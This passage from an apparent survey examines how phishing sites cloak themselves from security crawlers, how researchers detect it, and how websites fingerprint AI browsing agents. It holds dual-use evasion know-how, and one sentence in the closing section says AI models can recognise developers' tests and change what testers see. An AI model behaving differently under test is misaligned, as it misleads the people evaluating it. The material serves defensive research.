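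That conclusion applies to popular websites. Some cloaking sites block university networks, so an operator looking for phishing may need a home connection, even though a researcher studying advertising doesn't.

VPN services offer many locations at a low price, but the locations they advertise are not always accurate. Singh and colleagues recorded 221 addresses from the four services. A location database contradicted the advertised country for 24 of them, and another 24 failed a test of how quickly they responded to a computer in the advertised city. The researchers discarded the data from all 48. A crawler that relied on the advertised locations could report that a site showed nothing harmful in a country it had never reached.

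An operator can save resources by working in stages, as Dagger did, and using the resource-intensive profiles only on pages that look suspicious when fetched with the lighter ones. But a site that sends the same harmless page to every lighter profile will never reach the later stages.

### Disguises with something in common

Comparing copies reveals cloaking only if the site serves different pages to at least two of the crawler's profiles. Suppose each profile independently has a 30% chance of receiving the harmful page. Two profiles will receive different pages 42% of the time, and 11 profiles will receive at least two different pages about 98% of the time. These figures don't hold if all the profiles share a trait that the site checks. They then all receive the harmless page, the distances between copies are close to zero, and the cloaking goes undetected. If a fifth of cloaking sites check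 such a trait, the method can detect at most 80% of these sites, however many profiles the operator adds.

The 2016 system's profiles were less varied than they appear in the table of settings. The phone profile was desktop Chrome imitating a phone, and the automation tool Selenium controlled all the Chrome profiles. Changing the user agent, the referrer or the network did not remove the traces that Selenium leaves in a browser.

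Jonker, Krumnow and Vlot, in *Fingerprint surface-based detection of web bot detectors*, examined 14 automated browsers and found that ordinary fingerprinting methods could identify the vast majority of them. Running a browser without a window usually added more telltale traits. The researchers also found one site that blocked Selenium from the second visit onwards. When they renamed one property that Selenium adds to the browser, the site let them through on all 30 visits. To this site, eleven browser profiles that all had that property would have looked like the same visitor.

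Jonker and colleagues then searched the front pages of the million most popular websites for code that checks for such traits, and found it on 12.8% of them. Most of this code targeted an automated browser called PhantomJS. To see whether sites acted on what they detected, they compared what people and automated browsers saw on 108 of them. They attributed differences on 29 sites to bot detection. Fifteen showed the automated browsers fewer advertisements, and ten showed them an error or withheld the main page.

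A phishing site can run code that recognizes a crawler's browser profiles by a trait they share. The crawler's operator can reduce this risk by using different automation tools and real phones, so that no single trait marks every profile. Invernizzi and colleagues proposed that visitors' own browsers could supply the second copy of the page for comparison with the crawler's.

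## Adaptive crawling, code analysis and evidence from real visitors

A crawler with a fixed set of profiles can miss a site that recognises a trait they share or accepts only a kind of visitor that none of them resembles. Covering every possible visitor soon requires a lot of crawling, since 17 browser settings, 10 countries and 3 kinds of network already make 510 profiles. The crawler's operator can instead try to predict which profile a site will accept, or read the cloaking code when the site sends it to the crawler. Another approach is to use evidence from real visitors, because a phishing site has to show its victims the phishing page.

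### Choosing a profile for each site

The crawler in *PhishParrot* chooses its profile by looking up similar sites it has visited before. This relies on phishers reusing kits, since two sites built from the same kit probably turn away the same visitors.

The crawler first makes a simple visit and records the domain's registration and security certificate, the requests and responses that load the page, and the page's text and HTML tags. It may receive only the harmless version, but that is still informative, because some kits send every suspected crawler to the same well-known website. Cloaking the page also doesn't hide the domain's registration details.

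The system then turns each kind of information into a list of 1,536 numbers, called a vector, so that similar descriptions get similar vectors. It searches a database of past visits for vectors u that point in nearly the same direction as the new site's vector v, using the cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The system considers cases that score above 0.65 and picks five that reached phishing content and five that failed, avoiding near-copies. A language model compares the ten cases and proposes the browser headers, country and type of network for a second visit. It also gives its reasons and a guess at the intended victims.

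The researchers made 33,432 visits in February 2025 to build the first database. Three security engineers judged whether each visit had reached phishing content. The database contains 624 successes and 1,223 failures on which all three agreed.

The test in March 2025 compared this crawler with two others on the same 32,487 suspicious addresses. One imitated a standard analysis environment by running Chrome without a window on a Linux machine in an American data centre. The other picked one of the 510 profiles at random for each address. The table shows how often three phishing detectors correctly classified what each crawler collected.

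| Detector | What it examines | Standard environment | Random profile | *PhishParrot* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatPhishDetector | Page code and screenshot, read by a language model | 58.9% | 64.4% | 92.7% |
| VisualPhishnet | Screenshot | 50.8% | 52.4% | 84.7% |
| StackModel | Web address and page code | 54.6% | 54.4% | 86.7% |

A random profile worked little better than the standard environment, which suggests that a crawler has to resemble the particular visitors a site targets. The cheapest of the three language models tested cost $0.002 per address, and the process took about six seconds longer than a standard visit.

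The model proposed 91 different profiles, but 54% of its choices were home connections in Japan and 31% were American data centres. *PhishParrot* interprets this as evidence of whom attackers target. The pattern may equally reflect the reports in the database, since the model chose profiles by following past cases. The random crawler appeared to be in Japan only about one time in ten, so a crawler that always used Chrome on a Japanese home connection, which the test did not include, might have achieved much of the improvement without a language model.

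### Labels that cloaking can mislead

To calculate accuracy, the researchers counted a site as phishing if at least five of the products on VirusTotal flagged it as malicious within a week. Many of those products depend on crawlers, so cloaking can cause errors in their results too.

Two other experiments show how much VirusTotal can miss. In *PhishDecloaker* (2024), Teoh, Lin and colleagues put 400 test phishing pages behind CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. VirusTotal flagged none of them within a week. In the Spartacus study, Zhang, Sun and colleagues submitted 40,852 reported phishing sites that had hidden from a crawler-like browser. After five days, 24,154 of them (59%) had not been flagged by either VirusTotal or Google Safe Browsing.

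These gaps can both inflate and lower *PhishParrot*'s measured accuracy. Its verdict counts as correct when it and VirusTotal both miss a cloaked site, but as a false alarm when it exposes a site that VirusTotal missed. The detection rate of 95.0% therefore applies only to phishing sites that VirusTotal's products recognised.

*PhishParrot* also removed most of ChatPhishDetector's false alarms, which is harder to explain. The detector correctly passed 52.4% of the sites labelled harmless when the standard crawler collected the pages, and 89.6% when *PhishParrot* did. Getting past cloaking should reveal more phishing, which would explain more alarms but not fewer false ones. Perhaps harmless sites had shown security checks to the standard crawler, which ran from a data centre, and the detector mistook these for phishing. The paper does not investigate this.

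Some figures also contradict one another. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of phishing sites caught and the share of harmless sites passed, so it must lie between them. For StackModel in the standard environment, those shares are 53.9% and 45.4%, but the stated accuracy is 54.6%, which may be because different figures leave out different failed visits. The baseline is also very weak, since calling every address harmless would have been right 52.9% of the time. Three different detectors improved, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the 33.8-point gain for ChatPhishDetector is not a reliable measure of how much adaptive crawling helps.

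### Running every branch of the code

With client-side cloaking, the page's code contains both the check and the instructions for showing the phishing content, so the crawler doesn't have to guess the right profile. *CrawlPhish* uses forced execution, in which a modified browser runs every branch of the code whether or not its condition holds. For example, if a script shows a login form when the mouse has moved and otherwise leaves the page blank, the browser runs both branches and takes a screenshot after each, so the form appears without any mouse movement. If the page checks the mouse and then the referrer, the browser goes through both checks in the same way.

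The sites in the study produced an average of 46 screenshots each. The system compares each one with a screenshot from an ordinary visit using perceptual hashes, which are short summaries of images that barely change when the image changes slightly. If any screenshot differs enough, the system marks the site as cloaked. Scrambled code hinders the system much less than it hinders a human analyst, because the browser can run code that the analyst would struggle to understand.

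Time is a greater obstacle. Analysis took about 30 seconds per site on average, but some scripts ran far longer, so the researchers set a limit of 195 seconds. Of the 35 cloaked sites that the system missed in its accuracy test, 32 had code that ran past the limit. An attacker who knew the method could put many slow loops before the phishing content. For such cases, *CrawlPhish* suggests adding symbolic execution, which works out what conditions would lead to a given branch of the code. The 29 false alarms came from pages that had not finished loading in the ordinary browser and from slight shifts in layout.

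Forced execution cannot reveal a decision made on the server. Suppose a fake bank site sends an error page to every visitor from a data centre, including the crawler. The crawler receives a few lines of text and perhaps no code, so running every branch only produces the error page again. In the earlier notation, a site shows f(c) = r(s(c)), where s(c) is the part of the visitor's context that reaches the site and r is the site's rule. Client-side cloaking sends r to the crawler, which can then work out what visitors with other signals would see. With server-side cloaking, the crawler receives only r(s(c1)), the result for its own signals, and many different rules could produce that result.

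A site can also combine the two kinds of cloaking by having code in the browser send information to the server, which then decides what the visitor sees. The spammers that Wang and Ma studied in 2006 did this. Forced execution can make the code send its request but cannot control the server's answer. *CrawlPhish* found no phishing sites using this combination in 2018 and 2019. It suggests changing the browser's apparent traits before each request and comparing the answers, which brings back the problem of choosing profiles.

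The method also starts from known phishing sites. Legitimate pages have many code branches that change their appearance, such as menus and error messages, so a different screenshot is weak evidence of cloaking on an unknown site. A phishing detector would still have to classify what the hidden branch showed.

### Pages behind a CAPTCHA

With a genuine CAPTCHA, the server checks the answer before it sends the page behind the puzzle. The code for the fake CAPTCHAs in the *CrawlPhish* study instead ran entirely in the browser.

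Teoh and colleagues tested four kinds of genuine CAPTCHA against Google Safe Browsing, Microsoft SmartScreen and VirusTotal. Each service received the addresses of 100 pages protected by each kind and 100 pages without a CAPTCHA. All three services flagged every unprotected page within 24 hours and none of the protected ones within a week. Such CAPTCHAs are free and easy to add to a phishing page.

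*PhishDecloaker* tries to solve CAPTCHAs visually, as a person would, so it doesn't need to interpret scrambled code. One model looks for a CAPTCHA in a screenshot, another identifies its type by comparing it with stored examples, and a solver for that type then attempts it. On CAPTCHA-protected phishing pages, the system raised the detection rate of existing detectors from zero to an average of about 74%. In a 30-day field study, it was needed to find 66 of 869 phishing sites (7.6%). Legitimate sites use CAPTCHAs too, so a detector still has to examine the page behind one.

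### AI agents that browse like a victim

In 2026, researchers began to let AI agents conduct the whole visit. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its next step based on what it has found so far. It can read a page, inspect a screenshot, search the web for a company's reputation or follow links to deeper pages, and it keeps a memory of earlier cases.

*TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026) divides the investigation of a suspicious message between two agents. The first receives the message and a made-up identity with a password and payment card, and behaves like someone who believes the message. It clicks and fills in forms in a full desktop browser while separate software records the screen and network traffic. The second agent never visits the site. It works through a checklist of known attack methods and has to cite a recording for each finding. The recording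 helps against cloaking because the site might show something different on a second visit.

In a test on 241 phishing and 467 harmless addresses, the system caught 78% of the phishing sites, and 94% of its alarms were correct. The best of three detectors that each judged a single snapshot caught 25%. The system's results imply about 12 false alarms, or 2.6% of the harmless sites. That rate is acceptable for the intended use, checking links that people have already reported. But if only 1% of the links checked were phishing, roughly three quarters of the alarms would be false.

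Most of the improvement came from pages that a snapshot detector could access but misclassified, such as forms without a company logo and requests to connect a cryptocurrency wallet. The system caught all 12 phishing pages that asked for something other than a username and password. It caught only two of the 12 pages hidden behind CAPTCHAs or similar obstacles, the same number as one of the snapshot detectors. The sample is small, but it gives little evidence that a browsing agent can already get past such checks reliably.

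The test also provides little evidence about server-side cloaking, because the researchers first removed addresses that returned an error, which excluded any site that had cloaked itself that way. In a separate trial, the team checked 71 live sites received during a real deployment. Eighteen of them blocked a standard automated browser but opened normally in an ordinary one, so an agent using the automated browser could not have examined them, however skilled it was at using web pages.

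### Using the visitor's own copy

A real visitor's browser already has the network, device and history that a crawler has to imitate to pass as a victim. If the browser can compare its copy of a page with the crawler's, the crawler's operator no longer has to disguise the crawler to obtain the copy shown to victims.

*Cloaker Catcher* does this with a browser extension. When someone clicks a Google result or advertisement, the extension first checks lists of known good and bad sites and the person's own browsing history. If it finds no match, it sends the page's address to a server, which returns a compact model of what its crawler has seen there. The extension summarises the visitor's page as two simhashes, one for text and one for HTML tags, and compares them with the model. This typically adds a few tenths of a second at most.

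The model groups the crawler's copies, so a page that alternates between two honest versions can have a group for each. For each group, let d be the distance in bits between the visitor's copy and the group's centre. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the distances found when the group was formed. The visitor's copy does not fit the group if

d − R − μ > Tσ

where R is a fixed allowance for harmless differences between crawlers and visitors, such as added advertisements, and T sets how unusual a difference must be. The extension suspects cloaking if the copy fits none of the groups. For text, the researchers chose R = 15 and T = 2.1. If a group has μ = 4 and σ = 2, the visitor's copy fits up to a distance of about 23 bits. For a page that never changes, μ and σ are zero and the limit is 15. The allowance prevents many false alarms but gives an attacker room to make a small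 change, such as adding a single button.

On 6,503 labelled pages, the method found 97.1% of the cloaked ones and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others. An automated browser, not real users, collected these pages. It posed as both visitor and crawler but did not use Google's network addresses. The test shows that the method can separate cloaking from ordinary page changes, but does not measure the main advantage of using real visitors.

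Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% matters when cloaking is rare. The researchers found cloaking in 0.36% of results for popular searches, so nearly half of the warnings would be false. The actual share should be lower, because the labelled set left out pages whose two copies were identical, and the method would almost never flag those.

The page, which may show a name or bank balance, never leaves the visitor's computer, but the server receives the address of each page it has to check. *Cloaker Catcher* mentions sending addresses in batches to hide which one the person visited, but the prototype does not do this. The first visitor to a page that the server has not crawled gets no verdict. The server then crawls the page five times, an hour apart, so a short-lived phishing site could collect many passwords before the model is complete.

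The 2016 study that used 11 crawling profiles proposed two related designs but did not build them. Both use a digest, a short summary of a page that allows approximate comparison. In one, the search engine or advertising network makes the digest from its crawler's copy, while in the other, the visitor's browser makes it from the page the visitor received. The next table compares the two designs with *Cloaker Catcher*.

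| Design | Where the comparison happens | What the visitor's browser sends | Who gets protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cloaker Catcher* | Visitor's browser | Address of the page | The current visitor, if a model exists |
| Crawler's digest attached to the link | Visitor's browser | Nothing, unless the visitor agrees to report suspicious pages | The current visitor |
| Visitor's digest reported anonymously | Search engine or advertising network | Digest of the page | Later visitors |

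Attaching the digest to the link avoids a separate request to a server, but the digest may be out of date. If a news site has changed its front page since the last crawl, every reader could get a false warning of an attack. The search engine could crawl such sites more often or tolerate larger differences on them, but tolerance also makes cloaking easier.

Reporting the visitor's digest handles stale copies better. If the digest does not match the search engine's copy, the search engine can immediately crawl the page again. If the new copy matches, the page had simply changed. If it still differs, the site is probably showing the crawler and the visitor different pages, and the search engine can remove the link. However, the first victims get no warning. The search engine already knows which link the visitor clicked, so the main new privacy risk is that a digest could reveal something from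 a page behind a login.

This design also has to handle false reports, since a shop could send invented digests to get a competitor removed from the results. The 2016 study suggested limiting how often each browser can report and following the majority, which should work for a page with thousands of visitors. But a phishing page may have only a few visitors, and a single honest report about it might look much like a malicious one.

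### Making visitors look like crawlers

Spartacus, the browser extension by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, uses cloaking to protect the visitor. It adds a word such as "bot" to the browser's user agent and removes the referrer. A cloaking site that classifies the visitor as a crawler then sends the harmless page instead of the phishing content. The extension doesn't need to detect that the site is harmful.

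In the nine-month test described earlier, an ordinary browser and the Spartacus browser visited the same 160,728 reported phishing addresses. The researchers counted a visit as protected if the Spartacus browser's page differed from the ordinary browser's and contained no signs of phishing. This was true of 132,247 addresses (82.3%). A visit to a site that had already stopped phishing could also count as protected if the site's page varied between visits.

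Smaller tests changed one signal at a time. Changing the user agent protected the browser on 4,028 of 4,905 sites, while removing the referrer did so on 16. Sending the request through an Amazon data centre, with the user agent and referrer unchanged, protected the browser on 7,540 of 8,474 sites. Relaying requests this way is off by default because the relay could monitor everything the person visits. Removing the referrer might be more useful now, since the fake bank sites that Fortra described in 2026 showed their login page only to people arriving from a search engine.

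Spartacus complements blocklists because most of the sites it fails against do not use cloaking, so crawlers can catch them. The researchers submitted 4,674 such sites to Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal. Together, the services flagged 4,598, and a manual check found that the other 76 were not phishing sites.

Spartacus rarely disrupted honest sites at the time. Of 60,848 popular domains, 274 (0.45%) blocked the Spartacus browser or gave it a different layout, and many of the layout differences did not affect how the site worked. The researchers attribute this to keeping the rest of the user agent intact, since honest sites mostly use it to identify the browser version and look for bots in other ways. That may be less true now. Gundelach and colleagues found in 2026 that about 15% of popular sites refused a headless browser, mostly because of how it identified itself. Another drawback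 of Spartacus is that protected visitors never see the phishing page, so they cannot report it.

If many people used Spartacus, attackers would face a dilemma. They could keep turning away everyone who looks like a crawler and lose those victims, or let them in and expose the phishing page to crawlers that look the same. The earlier model shows when an attacker would give in. Showing the page is worthwhile if (1 − q)G > qL, where q is the chance that a visitor with a given signal is a crawler, G is the gain from a victim and L is the loss from being seen by a crawler. Dividing by qG gives

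(1 − q)/q > L/G

The left side is the number of protected people per crawler among visitors with that signal. If L is a hundred times G, the attacker should keep hiding the page until protected people outnumber crawlers by more than a hundred to one. Above that ratio, Spartacus no longer hides the page from its users, but crawlers with the same signal can see it and add it to a blocklist.

The dilemma holds only while the attacker cannot tell Spartacus users from crawlers. A site could let Spartacus users in by blocking only the exact user agents of known crawlers. A crawler could then get in by changing its user agent slightly. A site could also look for finer differences, such as the order of the lines in a request. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that security companies run Spartacus in their own crawlers so that these details match too.

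Attackers can also switch to checking for something that people do and crawlers don't, such as solving a CAPTCHA. A phisher who does this can admit Spartacus users and still keep most crawlers away. In the *CrawlPhish* experiment, 98% of the paid participants got past an imitation robot test, and in tests by Teoh and colleagues, genuine CAPTCHAs kept out every service. These results are less reassuring than the prediction by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, who expected CAPTCHAs to be a poor choice for attackers because they annoy victims and because programs were learning to solve them.

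## How attackers respond to better detection

When crawlers learn to pass one check, attackers can switch to another. Researchers rarely see attackers make that decision, so they infer it when a new check spreads after a defence has improved. That inference is often reasonable but seldom certain. Some attackers don't respond at all. In *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities*, Nahapetyan, Khare and colleagues (2025) found that some phishing sites appearing in July 2024 still used a free kit that its author had last updated in 2017.

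### New addresses and broader blocklists

A crawler's operator can get around a blocklist of known network addresses by renting new ones. Some attackers therefore block whole organisations. Imperva, a security company, identified more than 400 organisations in blocklists taken from phishing sites, over 100 of them security companies or anti-phishing services. Some lists covered every address an organisation owned, so its crawler would have had to move to an unrelated network to get past them.

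Other phishing pages contain code that uses a commercial service to look up what kind of network the visitor's IP address belongs to. Nahapetyan and colleagues analysed 434,050 phishing pages collected between August 2023 and January 2025 and found such lookups on 19,869 of them (4.6%). One example redirected visitors whose addresses belonged to hosting companies, content delivery networks or educational networks. Some lookups may not be for cloaking, since a page could also use the result to tailor its message.

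The researchers' crawler was on an educational network, but they could still group the pages that turned it away, because those pages ran other recognisable code first.

### Checks on behaviour

Crawlers built on real browsers can pass many of the simpler checks. The main change in phishing sites' cloaking from 2018 to 2019 was the spread of interaction checks, which ask visitors to do something. Zhang and colleagues found these checks on 40.11% of cloaked sites in 2018 and 61.23% in 2019. The share using timing or random display fell from 40.29% to 21.14%, while the share using fingerprinting hardly changed. Much of that fall reflects the growing number of cloaked sites, since timing and random display became only slightly rarer among phishing sites as a whole.

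The dates support the idea that phishers turned to notification requests because automation tools could close message boxes. Phishing pages were already using message boxes when the study began in June 2018, while notification requests first appeared in the data that November. The November date is more informative because the crawl had already been running for five months, whereas the message boxes may be much older than June 2018.

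By 2023, pop-ups of any kind had become rare. Nahapetyan and colleagues found them on 1,323 pages, or 0.3%, compared with as many as 6.7% of the sites in the earlier study. They suggest that browser makers may have caused the decline. In late 2019, Firefox began requiring visitors to interact with a page before it could ask to send notifications, because people mostly ignored the requests. The change was meant to reduce annoyance, but it may also have made pop-ups less useful for cloaking.

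The decline may also be smaller than it appears. Zhang and colleagues forced every branch of a page's code to run, whereas the later study's crawler recorded only what ran during a 45-second visit without clicking. If a page now waits for a click before showing a notification request, that crawler would have missed it.

### Code that is harder to analyse

Attackers obfuscate, or scramble, their client-side code to make it harder to analyze. The share of phishing sites with obfuscated code rose from 20.79% in 2018 to 24.04% in 2019. Zhang and colleagues traced one pop-up check through several versions. Its code was plain in June 2018, and by October the attackers had encoded it but left its structure much the same. Later versions encrypted the check and supplied the key only in the request for the page, so an analyst who had saved the page but not the original request could not decrypt it.

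Encryption of this kind seems to have stayed uncommon. Nahapetyan and colleagues sorted their pages into 11,377 groups, each probably built from the same kit. About 21% of the groups used some form of obfuscation, but only 36 groups called the browser's standard decryption function. The 21% is a share of groups, so it does not show whether obfuscation has become more or less common among sites since 2019.

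Attackers can also move the code to the server, where analysts cannot get it. *Server-Side Phishing*, an article from the security company Hunt.io, describes a campaign that moved its check of stolen login details from the browser to the server, probably to hinder analysis. That code checked passwords rather than visitors, but moving a cloaking rule to the server would hide it in the same way. The server would then have less information about each visitor, unless code in the page still collected it.

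### Two campaigns against bank customers

The campaign that hid fake bank sites from anyone who did not arrive through a search engine became widely known in August 2026 as "Chameleon SEO Poisoning" (SEO is search engine optimisation). The security company Fortra named the campaign, and its intelligence team followed it for three months, according to Markovic. Zscaler, another security company, describes a separate campaign that also used a referrer check while spreading a tampered software installer.

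The attackers Fortra describes could also mislead the hosting companies and domain registrars that can take a site down. A company that investigates a complaint by opening the address sees what looks like an abandoned site. Fortra therefore asks these companies to accept evidence from scans that imitate a visitor arriving from a search engine, even if they find nothing wrong when they visit the site themselves.

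The second campaign, which Arghire reported on 5 November 2026 and attributed to a single attacker, shows returning visitors a fake suspension notice. This interferes with any process where a crawler finds the page and someone returns to confirm it. The notice may be more useful to the attacker than an error message because it suggests that the hosting company has already acted.

Some attackers tie a phishing page to one intended victim. NVISO's *Shedding Light on PoisonSeed’s Phishing Kit* (2025) examines a kit that imitates the login pages of bulk-email companies. The link contains the victim's email address, which the kit also stores in an encrypted cookie for the server to verify. Anyone who checks the site without those details may not see what the victim saw.

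### Why repeat visits are not independent evidence

If a page shows its harmful version at random on 30% of visits, a single fetch misses that version 70% of the time. If the page makes a new random choice on each visit, three fetches all miss it 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of the time, and ten all miss it about 3% of the time, so a crawler can usually detect such a page by fetching it repeatedly.

If the site makes the choice once for each visitor and remembers it, a crawler it recognises gets the same result every time. The crawler then has a 70% chance of missing the harmful version, whether it fetches the page three times or ten.

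The difference affects how far an analyst should trust a series of clean results. Suppose half of all reported links are harmful, every harmful page uses the 30% rule, and the scanner never misjudges what it receives. After ten clean fetches, the chance that the link is harmful is about 2.7% if the site makes a new random choice at each fetch. If the site recognizes the crawler and repeats its first choice, the chance is still 41%, the same as after one fetch, and the analyst can't tell from the ten results which case applies.

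The November bank sites show the phishing page on the first visit and a suspension notice after that, so later visits misleadingly suggest that the problem is over. This causes trouble for crawlers that work in stages to save resources. If a quick first visit only checks that the site is online, the site treats the thorough scan that follows as a returning visitor and shows it the suspension notice.

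A second fetch provides new evidence only if the site cannot link it to the first. Changing the network address may not be enough, because the site could still recognize the browser fingerprint. In the 2020 tests, Google's crawler used hundreds of addresses but only two browser fingerprints.

### What a check costs the attacker

Each check an attacker adds may turn away victims. A user study by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough measure of how many. The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to try to see text hidden behind three checks. After excluding 121 people whose browsers had altered the web address, they found that 42.55% of the rest got past the notification request.

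A simple model shows when such a loss is worth accepting. The letters s and L have new meanings here. Suppose a site without a filter receives v victims an hour and lasts T hours, so it reaches vT victims. A filter keeps a share s of them and multiplies the site's life by L. The site then reaches

sv × LT = sL × vT

victims, so the filter pays only if s × L > 1. With the notification request, s = 0.4255, and the site has to last more than 2.35 times as long. With the imitation robot test, which 97.72% of people passed, it has to last only 1.02 times as long. The mouse check turned nobody away in the study, so any extra life is a gain.

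Detection was slow enough to meet even the highest of these thresholds. No blocklist detected the test sites with notification requests within a week, and one real site that used the method was still online in January 2020, eight months after Zhang and colleagues first saw it.

In the model, adding a filter takes no money or effort, the people it turns away are as likely as anyone else to hand over a password, and victims keep arriving at the same rate. The second assumption may make the notification request look worse than it is. People who refuse permission may be warier than average, and Zhang and colleagues expect that someone already taken in by an urgent message would be more likely to agree. But the participants were paid, which gave them a reason to agree that ordinary visitors don't have.

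The assumption about when victims arrive matters more. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a year-long study by Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), recorded 4.8 million victims visiting phishing pages, at least 7.42% of whom gave away their login details. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. If victims arrive steadily for 21 hours and then stop, the attacker gains nothing from keeping the site up longer, so L can effectively be no more than 21/T. A filter can then benefit the attacker only if the site would otherwise have lasted less than 21 × s hours. The table applies this limit to the three checks and to a page that shows its harmful version to 30% of visitors.

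| Filter | Share of victims kept (s) | Life must grow by a factor of more than | Can pay only if the unfiltered site would last less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movement | 100% | 1 | 21 hours |
| Imitation robot test | 97.72% | 1.02 | 20.5 hours |
| Notification request | 42.55% | 2.35 | 8.9 hours |
| Random display, 30% of visits | 30% | 3.33 | 6.3 hours |

Netcraft's *Ultimate Fraud Prevention* gives a median takedown time of 8 hours for fake bank sites in 2024 and 2025. Netcraft sells takedowns, so its figure may be shorter than the industry's. If an unfiltered site lasted 8 hours, a notification request could increase the number of victims by at most 12%, while a fake CAPTCHA could increase it by more than 150%. This may help explain why random display was one of the rarer checks in 2018 and 2019, though notification requests were about as rare.

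The 21-hour limit is approximate. Blocklists and takedowns ended some of those campaigns, which might otherwise have kept drawing victims for longer. The limit also suits email better than search results. Most people who open a phishing email do so soon after it arrives, but people search for their bank's login page every day. The Chameleon campaign therefore comes close to the model's assumption of steady arrivals. It also keeps most of its victims, because few people would type a misspelled bank address.

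Cloaking makes it hard to measure how long phishing sites last, just as it makes them hard to detect. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, monitored phishing pages and found that half survived no more than 94 hours. *7 Days Later* (2025) collected data from reported phishing sites every 30 minutes to see how long they stayed active. A monitor that revisits a site needs a way to tell a real closure from a fake one. Otherwise, it may record a site as closed because of a suspension notice when the site is still collecting passwords.

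### Replacing a site instead of hiding it

The model also leaves out attackers' option to abandon a blocked site and set up another. *One Phishing Kit, 29 Fake Banks* (Talampas, 2026) describes a single kit behind 29 fake bank sites on disposable domains. Reputation services had little or no information on most of these domains when they first appeared. Fake shops can return within hours of a takedown (Pogorelec, 2026, *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown*).

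Suppose the attacker replaces each lost site immediately, at a cost k, and victims keep arriving at the same rate. Let E be what an unfiltered site earns during its life, so the attacker's profit over that time is E − k. With a filter, earnings over the same time fall to sE, but the attacker needs fewer replacements, so their cost falls to k/L. The filter pays if

sE − k/L > E − k

which is the same as

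k/E > (1 − s) / (1 − 1/L)

If a filter makes sites last ten times as long, a notification request is worth using as the filter only when replacing a site costs more than 64% of what an unfiltered site earns. For a fake CAPTCHA, the threshold is 2.5%. When replacing a site costs almost nothing, a filter that loses any victims is hardly worth using.

Attackers who replace a site also have to get people to visit the new one. A new domain may cost very little, but the attackers Fortra described had put time and resources into raising their sites in the search results, and they would have to do that again for a new site. This gave them more reason to hide their sites than attackers who can just send out another batch of messages.

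Attackers can replace seized domains cheaply, which also limits what takedowns achieve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* reports that the FBI seized the kit's main servers and thousands of domains in June 2026. By September, the security company Group-IB had found more than 700 new domains using the kit. It had linked over 10,000 domains to the kit before the seizures, so they may still have reduced its use considerably.

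### Checks that give a site away

A check can also help defenders recognise the kit that contains it. Nahapetyan and colleagues compared phishing pages by the browser functions their code called. Pages from the same kit shared 98.6% of these functions on average, while pages from different kits shared 15.9%. Kits with more elaborate code were easier to identify because each check added functions that the researchers could match.

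The developers of at least one kit seem to have noticed this problem. Tycoon2FA, which targets Microsoft 365 accounts, used Cloudflare's Turnstile, a free service that distinguishes people from programs. Defenders began treating Turnstile as a sign of the kit, and the developers removed it. Later versions drew their own puzzles in the browser, but Nahapetyan and colleagues list such puzzles among the features that make a widely used kit stand out.

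## Websites that recognise AI agents and AI models that recognise tests

The signals that identify a security crawler can also identify an AI agent that is booking a flight for its user. A website that recognises the agent can block it, charge for the visit or send it a different page. AI models can recognise some of the tests that developers use to check how they behave. This is a separate problem, because the model may change what its testers see, rather than a website changing what an agent sees.

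### Seven agents and 56 students

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website to find out what distinguishes AI agents from people. They tested OpenAI's Atlas Agent and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. For comparison, 56 students made 546 visits to do the same tasks.

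The site recorded 418 browser features, such as screen size and fonts, and 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse use. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a group's visits that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that group that are right. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone and 1 with both.

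With browser features alone, the classifier mostly confused Atlas Agent, Browser Use and Claude. All three run on the user's own computer, and they had the same browser fingerprint on the researchers' MacBook because the fingerprint mainly described the MacBook. Even 0.82 probably overstates how well browser features separate agents from people. The students used their own computers and the local agents used the researchers' machines, so the classifier could tell students from agents by recognising the machines. A customer's local agent would normally run on the customer's own laptop, so both would have the same fingerprint.

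Behaviour worked better because none of the agents handled a page as a person does. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas Agent and Comet pasted text into forms, and Claude usually filled in a field without any keystrokes. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed keys, but on average only 1 to 10 milliseconds apart. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. The agents scrolled in jumps, and their pointers appeared where they clicked without crossing the screen. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut for pasting while its browser reported that it was on a Mac, which is the kind of contradiction an anomaly rule catches. People can show some of these signs too, since they also paste text, and a visitor with a touchscreen has no pointer to move.

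When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser features raised the score to at least 0.93, but the same students and computers appeared in both the training and test data, so the improvement may not carry over to other people and machines. The classifier also has to put every visitor into one of eight groups, seven for known agents and one for people, so it would label a new agent as one of those seven or as a person.

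A perfect score on so few people also doesn't rule out false alarms. A fifth of the human visits is about 109. If a classifier makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which here is 2.7%. If 1% of a shop's visitors were agents, false alarms at that rate would outnumber the agents by more than two to one. The real uncertainty is larger because the visits came from only 56 students and so were not all independent.

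The researchers also tested Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. They turned on the AI bot controls in its free plan and had each agent do the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in its directory of verified bots and had therefore probably identified itself. It also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still finished their tasks. FP-Agent detected all seven agents. The comparison somewhat favours FP-Agent, because it was trained on the same agents and website, while Cloudflare's free controls mainly target crawlers that companies have declared. Paid services might detect more agents.

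### Signals from the connection

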